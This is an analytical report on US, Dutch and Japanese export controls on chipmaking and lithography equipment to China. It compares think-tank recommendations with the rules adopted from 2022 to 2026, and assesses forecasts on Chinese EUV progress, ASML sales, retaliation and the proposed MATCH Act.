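Earlier in 2022, CSET had advised the American government against unilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Its brief *Preserving the Chokepoints* examined where American suppliers make their machines. Applied Materials reported that half its manufacturing was in Singapore, and its American competitors KLA and Lam Research had also invested heavily abroad. An ordinary American control would not usually stop these companies from supplying China from their foreign plants. The foreign direct product rule could stop them for a while, but it would give toolmakers a reason to remove American technology from their products. Companies already had other reasons to build abroad, such as being near their customers, and most had felt little effect from export controls so far. CSET recommended a new multilateral regime for equipment, because Wassenaar was "too large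 and unwieldy".

According to CSIS, American officials moved first for two reasons. Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so each month of negotiation would have made the eventual controls weaker. Officials also wanted to show the allies that the United States would not ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Khan had made a similar argument for controlling American equipment alongside Dutch and Japanese lithography machines.

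The danger was that Dutch and Japanese companies would replace the American ones in the Chinese market. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those companies had not found it worth the research cost to compete in these product lines, but they might have if the American sellers were gone.

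Companies made the same objection to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which answered 43 public comments in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Many commenters pointed to the preference for multilateral controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and warned that foreign customers would "design out" American products. BIS replied that the Act allows it to move first when national security is urgent, and that it expected the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the controls later. The argument about urgency is fairly convincing, given how fast China was buying, but the expectation about Wassenaar is not, because Russia could veto any addition to the list.

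### The allies join in 2023

In late January 2023 the United States reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, though some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal". The three governments did not publish the terms, but people with knowledge of the talks confirmed that the agreement restricted advanced lithography machines and stopped Dutch and Japanese companies from filling the gaps left by American companies.

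CSIS concluded that the restrictions probably covered EUV and immersion machines. It based this partly on the NSCAI report and on CSET's description of these machines as China's top chokepoint. The match between CSIS's account and CSET's papers is therefore not independent evidence that CSET influenced the agreement.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list from 23 July 2023. The Dutch government had announced its own planned controls on 8 March, when ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need export licences for its most advanced immersion machines. The Dutch rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It does not mention China. The minister expected 24 licence applications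 at first and about 20 a year after that.

European law lets a member state control extra goods on grounds of public security, so the Dutch did not need Wassenaar's consent. Other EU members could copy the measure, but the Dutch government told parliament they might not do so at once, because few countries have such equipment.

The Dutch government decides on licences case by case, according to an ASML statement reprinted by TechPowerUp, and did not announce a presumption of denial. CSIS had pointed out that the Dutch might change this policy without publishing the change, so outsiders can judge it only by the results. Pan (2023) reported that the government let ASML keep shipping its advanced immersion machines to China until the end of 2023. The government then revoked part of a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation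 export license* (2024) that this affected a small number of Chinese customers.

### How the new formula caught immersion machines

The Dutch rule kept the old 45 nm limit but lowered the K factor from 0.35 to 0.25. For the best immersion machines, the calculated feature size fell from 50 nm to about 36 nm:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm

The new factor separates immersion machines from older "dry" ones. Any 193 nm machine with a numerical aperture above about 1.07 now falls under the 45 nm limit. Without water, the aperture cannot exceed 1, so the formula cannot give a dry machine a resolution below 48 nm.

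On its own, the new factor would have covered ASML's leading immersion models, old and new. The Dutch narrowed the rule with a second test, called dedicated chuck overlay, which measures how accurately a machine can align a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Multiple patterning depends on this accuracy. The rule applied only to machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. In practice that meant the NXT:2000i and later models, according to Flaherty in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*.

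The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i still needed no Dutch licence. Their overlay is less accurate, but a fab can use them for multiple patterning if it accepts more spoiled chips. The first Dutch rule was therefore much narrower than CSET's proposal, which covered immersion machines as a class.

### The older immersion machines

BIS adopted the same formula in October 2023, effective 17 November. It listed machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less and added those above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm. For the second, less accurate group, it cut the de minimis threshold to zero if the machine was going to a fab that made advanced chips, so a Dutch machine with any controlled American content then needed an American licence. Four years earlier, the 25 percent threshold had prevented Washington from blocking an EUV machine. ASML said the new rule affected a limited number of advanced sites.

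BIS exempted machines from any country that had put them on its own control list. The Dutch could therefore regain the licensing decisions by expanding their own controls, which they did in September 2024. The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), in force from 7 September, extended the Dutch licence requirement to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm. PhoneArena's *Chinese foundries get bad news from the Netherlands* identifies the affected models as the 1970i and 1980i. The minister's explanatory note gives the machines' possible military uses as the reason and does not mention the American exemption, so the American rule's effect on the decision is an inference. Neither country's overlay-based controls covered immersion machines with an overlay above 2.40 nm.

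The next American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024. BIS had found that Chinese firms were still buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology, much as *Preserving the Chokepoints* had warned, so it added two foreign direct product rules. One covers the most advanced equipment going to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment going to specially marked companies on the Entity List.

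Both rules apply very broadly, because a machine can be covered merely for containing a chip made with American tools, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every chip is made with them. But BIS largely exempted exports shipped from listed allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML's shipments from the Netherlands therefore remained subject mainly to Dutch controls.

The same rule relaxed American controls on older immersion machines. BIS moved those with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm to a new category for equipment that also has "legitimate applications" in making older chips. They no longer faced a China-wide licence requirement or a presumption of denial, but controls on particular buyers and uses still applied. BIS also restricted software for multiple patterning, measuring tools that improve overlay, and products that make immersion machines more productive.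 Without these restrictions, a fab could have bought an older machine and upgraded it.

### Servicing

Khan and Flynn had expected controls to wear down China's existing capacity by cutting off repairs. The American rules restricted servicing by Americans at advanced fabs. The Dutch rules require licences for specially designed parts and for the software and technology needed to use a machine, but they do not ban servicing itself. According to Fortune, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch in April 2024 to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese firms had bought before the controls took effect.

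This is partly a question of legal powers. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) treats controls on services as a separate category and describes gaps between the American and allied systems. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, was still recommending limits on servicing in 2026, along with a presumption of denial for all of China.

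### Recommendations and rules compared

| | What CSET's researchers proposed | What governments had adopted by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Keep blocking them | The Dutch had blocked them since 2019, before CSET's papers |
| Immersion machines | Deny them to China as a class | Dutch licences for an overlay up to 1.50 nm (2023), then 2.40 nm (2024) |
| Node threshold | 45 nm in 2020; preferably 28 or 16 nm in 2021 | 16/14 nm for logic chips |
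| Presumption of denial | All partner countries, for Chinese fabs | United States, for advanced equipment going to Chinese-owned fabs; Dutch policy officially case by case |
| Joint action | Agree controls jointly through a new forum | United States alone in October 2022; an unpublished understanding in January 2023, then national rules |
| Order of controls | Equipment before broad chip controls | Chips and American equipment on the same day; Dutch immersion machines 11 months later |
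| Civilian chip sales | Continue, with reporting on advanced AI chips | Licences required for the most powerful AI chips, whoever the Chinese buyer |
| Servicing | Expected controls to cut off repairs | American limits at advanced fabs; Dutch licences for parts, software and technology |
| Compensation | Research funding for American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers | None in the export rules; the US CHIPS Act (2022) subsidised fabs in the United States |

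## How the forecasts and the controls have held up, 2023 to 2026

Governments adopted narrower controls than CSET's researchers had proposed, so events since 2023 only partly test the researchers' predictions. Some of the forecast periods also end years from now.

### A Chinese EUV machine

CSET's researchers expected China to need at least a decade to make EUV machines on a commercial scale. CSET's 2021 paper *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* lists five things that would determine the pace: imported components, subsidies, knowledge gained by copying or theft, engineers with practical experience, and fabs willing to test unfinished machines. Engineers and willing fabs were harder to find than money, since subsidies probably exceeded what Chinese toolmakers could absorb. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment makers abroad, and few returned. CSET therefore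 repeated Khan's advice to control components as well as whole machines.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese government project closely involving Huawei had built a prototype EUV machine. It produces some EUV light but no working chips. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes how the team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates worked on reverse-engineering components. People in the project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. CSET had identified these routes, but the existing restrictions did not close them. According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, the government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

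China's prototype EUV machine is still a long way from producing chips commercially. AI Futures Project judges it roughly equal to the demonstration machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, and the same interval counted from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method uses the 23 years the whole industry took to develop EUV commercially, from 1997 to 2020. Adding 23 years to the start of China's effort gives 2038 or 2044, depending on whether 2015 or 2021 counts as a serious start.

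The forecast also covers immersion machines good enough for 7 nm production, using the same methods. The most advanced Chinese candidate is a 28 nm machine from the Huawei-affiliated firm Yuliangsheng. SMIC was reportedly testing the machine in 2025.

| Large-scale commercial use in China | From the industry's history | From ASML's comparable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines for 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
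| EUV machines for 5 nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These ranges rest almost entirely on ASML's experience, and China's could differ a lot. Chinese engineers know which approach worked and can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to generate the light from xenon. AI may also speed up their simulations and experiments, though AI Futures Project calls the size of that speedup a large source of uncertainty. But Chinese component suppliers have far less experience than ASML's. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China's prospects in March 2026. He predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, though ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

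CSET's ten-year forecast runs to 2031. To beat it, China would have to go from a prototype to mass production in about six years, half the time ASML took, so the forecast will probably hold. Khan gave feedback on AI Futures Project's work, so that work is not an entirely independent check on the forecast.

Sales data also show little Chinese progress in lithography. In CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen compared equipment makers' revenue in 2019 and 2024 and found that China's share of the lithography market had barely changed. Dutch firms had 79 percent of the market in 2024 and Japanese firms had 17 percent. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had only 4 percent even in i-line machines, which fabs use for older chips. However, market share lags behind technical progress, and the data exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself,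 such as any machine Huawei might build for its own fabs.

### Chips made without EUV

Khan had put the limit for immersion machines at 7 nm. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute. SMIC is also developing a 5 nm process with immersion machines and multiple patterning. The paper cites estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

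If that cost difference is per wafer, the difference per working chip is much larger. If 80 percent of TSMC's chips work, SMIC would get a quarter as many good chips from a wafer that costs about 1.45 times as much, so each good chip would cost nearly six times as much. AI Futures Project says SMIC has apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm. Khan's limit therefore understated what is physically possible, but it has held up well as a limit on what is commercially viable.

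The limit on quantity may matter more, because a 7 nm chip is a decent substitute for a 5 nm one. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, but AEI says most came from a stock of TSMC-made wafers. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into those chips, and it would have to rely increasingly on Chinese fabs. AEI puts China's production at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's capacity.

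Chinese fabs seem to have enough immersion machines to make far more 7 nm wafers than they do now. ASML sold 129 of these machines worldwide in 2024, and AEI estimates that about 90 went to China. Each could expose 2.4 million wafers a year if it ran nonstop. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. AEI concludes that these 90 machines alone could support several million 7 nm wafers.

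That is an upper limit, since no machine runs nonstop all year and many of these went to fabs that make older chips. But Huawei needs only a small fraction of it. If a wafer holds about 70 large dies, as in Khan and Mann's cost model, and one in five works, then 1.6 million good dies require about 115,000 wafers. The number of immersion machines probably didn't hold Huawei back in 2026. Low yields or shortages of other equipment, memory and packaging are likelier explanations.

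### Moving equipment between fabs

CSET's researchers thought Chinese firms were unlikely to divert equipment from permitted fabs to restricted ones. Lithography machines are hard to move in secret, but a restricted company doesn't have to move one if it can buy it through a fab that officials do not know it controls.

In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was building a network of fabs under other companies' names, which could let it buy American equipment indirectly. American Affairs (2026) describes a Huawei-led part of the chip industry that includes thousands of affiliated companies. American lawmakers also want to stop SMIC, Huawei and three other firms from buying equipment for older fabs and moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

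Most of this evidence concerns who owns the fabs and does not show how many machines have moved between sites. CSET may have been right about physical diversion while underestimating the broader problem. The effectiveness of rules that depend on the buyer is limited by what the government knows about the buyer. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

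### ASML's sales

Khan expected suppliers to lose sales for about two years and then recover as chipmakers built fabs elsewhere. ASML's sales to China instead rose sharply after the controls began. Its annual reports give these figures:

| | Sales to China | Share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €2.3 billion | 17% |
| 2021 | €2.7 billion | 15% |
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
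| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

Chinese firms had good reason to buy early, because the Dutch government phased in its controls on immersion machines between September 2023 and September 2024. Some of the buying was for ordinary expansion. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) links the growth in imports in 2023 to the construction of fabs for older chips.

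China still provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). ASML expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. Even so, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion, driven by demand for AI, and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier.

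Khan's conclusion that suppliers would lose little has held for ASML so far. His reasoning is harder to assess, because governments never imposed the full ban he analysed and he could not have counted on an AI boom of this size. Other equipment makers have more reason to worry. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024, American firms lost 7 percentage points of the market for machines that polish wafers flat, while Chinese firms gained 8. In dry etching, American firms lost 4 points and Chinese firms gained 9.

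### Chinese retaliation

CSET's researchers also thought China was unlikely to retaliate drastically. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their immersion rule, China's Ministry of Commerce announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. In December 2024, the day after the new American equipment rule took effect, the ministry banned exports of both metals to the United States.

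China went much further with rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them, mainly in response to American tariffs. In October it extended the requirement to some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made machines. China suspended the October measures for a year under the same truce that led BIS to suspend its ownership rule.

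This forecast looks like CSET's clearest mistake. The tariff war makes it hard to say how much of China's retaliation was a response to equipment controls, but the timing of the gallium measures suggests a direct link. Retaliation also appears to have worked, since Washington gave up one of its export rules, at least temporarily. AEI expects China to retaliate again if the United States and its allies adopt the measures AEI recommends.

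### The dispute over immersion machines

The current rules still let some Chinese fabs buy ASML's older NXT:1980 immersion machines. To end this, AEI proposes that officials control lithography machines according to what the machines can produce, regardless of the buyer's stated use, and apply a presumption of denial to all of China. Officials would then no longer need to work out which fabs Huawei controls.

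One of AEI's examples does not support its case. AEI cites SMIC's tests of a 28 nm immersion machine for 7 nm production as proof that exported machines are being put to advanced uses. The machine appears to be Yuliangsheng's, which is made in China, so export rules cannot keep it out of a Chinese fab.

AEI also wants ASML to stop servicing immersion machines already in China. If Chinese fabs have as much spare lithography capacity as AEI's figures suggest, ending service would affect their output much sooner than banning new sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, cites a manufacturing expert who says the machines need maintenance from ASML about every six months. CNAS concludes that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it, whereas continued servicing could keep the machines running for 30 years.

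This revives Khan and Flynn's 2020 argument about repairs and adds a timetable. But a machine that misses a service may lose accuracy without stopping, and the fab could move it to less demanding layers. Chinese engineers would also try to service the machines themselves. AEI reports that they have already built tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older equipment, despite American restrictions on the relevant software. A servicing ban would probably reduce Chinese output, but one expert's estimate is weak evidence that it would do so within a year.

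The main objection to tighter controls is that they help Chinese toolmakers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Feldgoise and Dohmen largely agree about the mechanism. They write that controls have given Chinese fabs more reason to buy domestic tools and help develop them, and have "almost certainly" raised demand for those tools. China's share of the market for wafer-polishing machines rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, the year after the first broad American controls.

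CNAS replies that China was committed to making its own equipment long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* supports this by citing the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. The roadmap already set a goal of domestic EUV production before 2030.

This answers only part of the objection. The Chinese government wanted domestic machines, but Chinese fabs did not want to use them. In 2023 the Financial Times quoted a Chinese chip executive who said that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. AI Futures Project considers an ASML machine by far the better choice for any Chinese firm that can get one. CSET found in 2021 that China lacked a fab willing to test unfinished machines. Controls supply one by removing the option of buying from ASML, and SMIC's trials of the Yuliangsheng machine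 are an early sign of this.

The size of the effect seems to depend on how good the Chinese alternatives already are. Chinese firms gained quickly in polishing, etching and deposition, where they had usable products, and hardly at all in lithography. A complete ban on immersion machines would therefore carry less risk of this kind than a ban on most other equipment. If AI Futures Project is right that China will lack a competitive immersion machine until the mid-2030s, the ban could restrict Chinese fabs for most of a decade. If Yuliangsheng meets its reported target of mass production in 2027, the benefit would be much smaller, and ASML would still have lost the sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the potential lost sales at up to $9 billion.

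### The rules and the bill before Congress

The basic system of 2024 was still in place in early December 2026, with a few changes. In April 2025 the Dutch government began requiring licences for more measuring and inspection equipment. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that let the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese plants, later replacing it with yearly licences.

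The MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026, would go much further. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Senate version would ban the sale and servicing anywhere in China of "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make itself, including immersion machines. It would also cut off all fabs run by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC from foreign equipment and technical support. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before the Commerce Department imposed American ones on their companies' products.

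The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), from the same month, is somewhat milder. It would give allies 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, and would require licences for servicing at advanced fabs instead of banning it. The law would expire after five years. But its legal reach is very wide, because it could cover foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or a chip made with American technology, and it would let BIS remove the exemptions that now leave control of ASML's exports mainly to the Dutch government.

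Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to take up in December. The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before.

The Dutch government strongly opposes the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch MPs then wrote to American lawmakers, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect. By 5 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according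 to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that if the bill becomes law, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and ask Washington not to enforce it.
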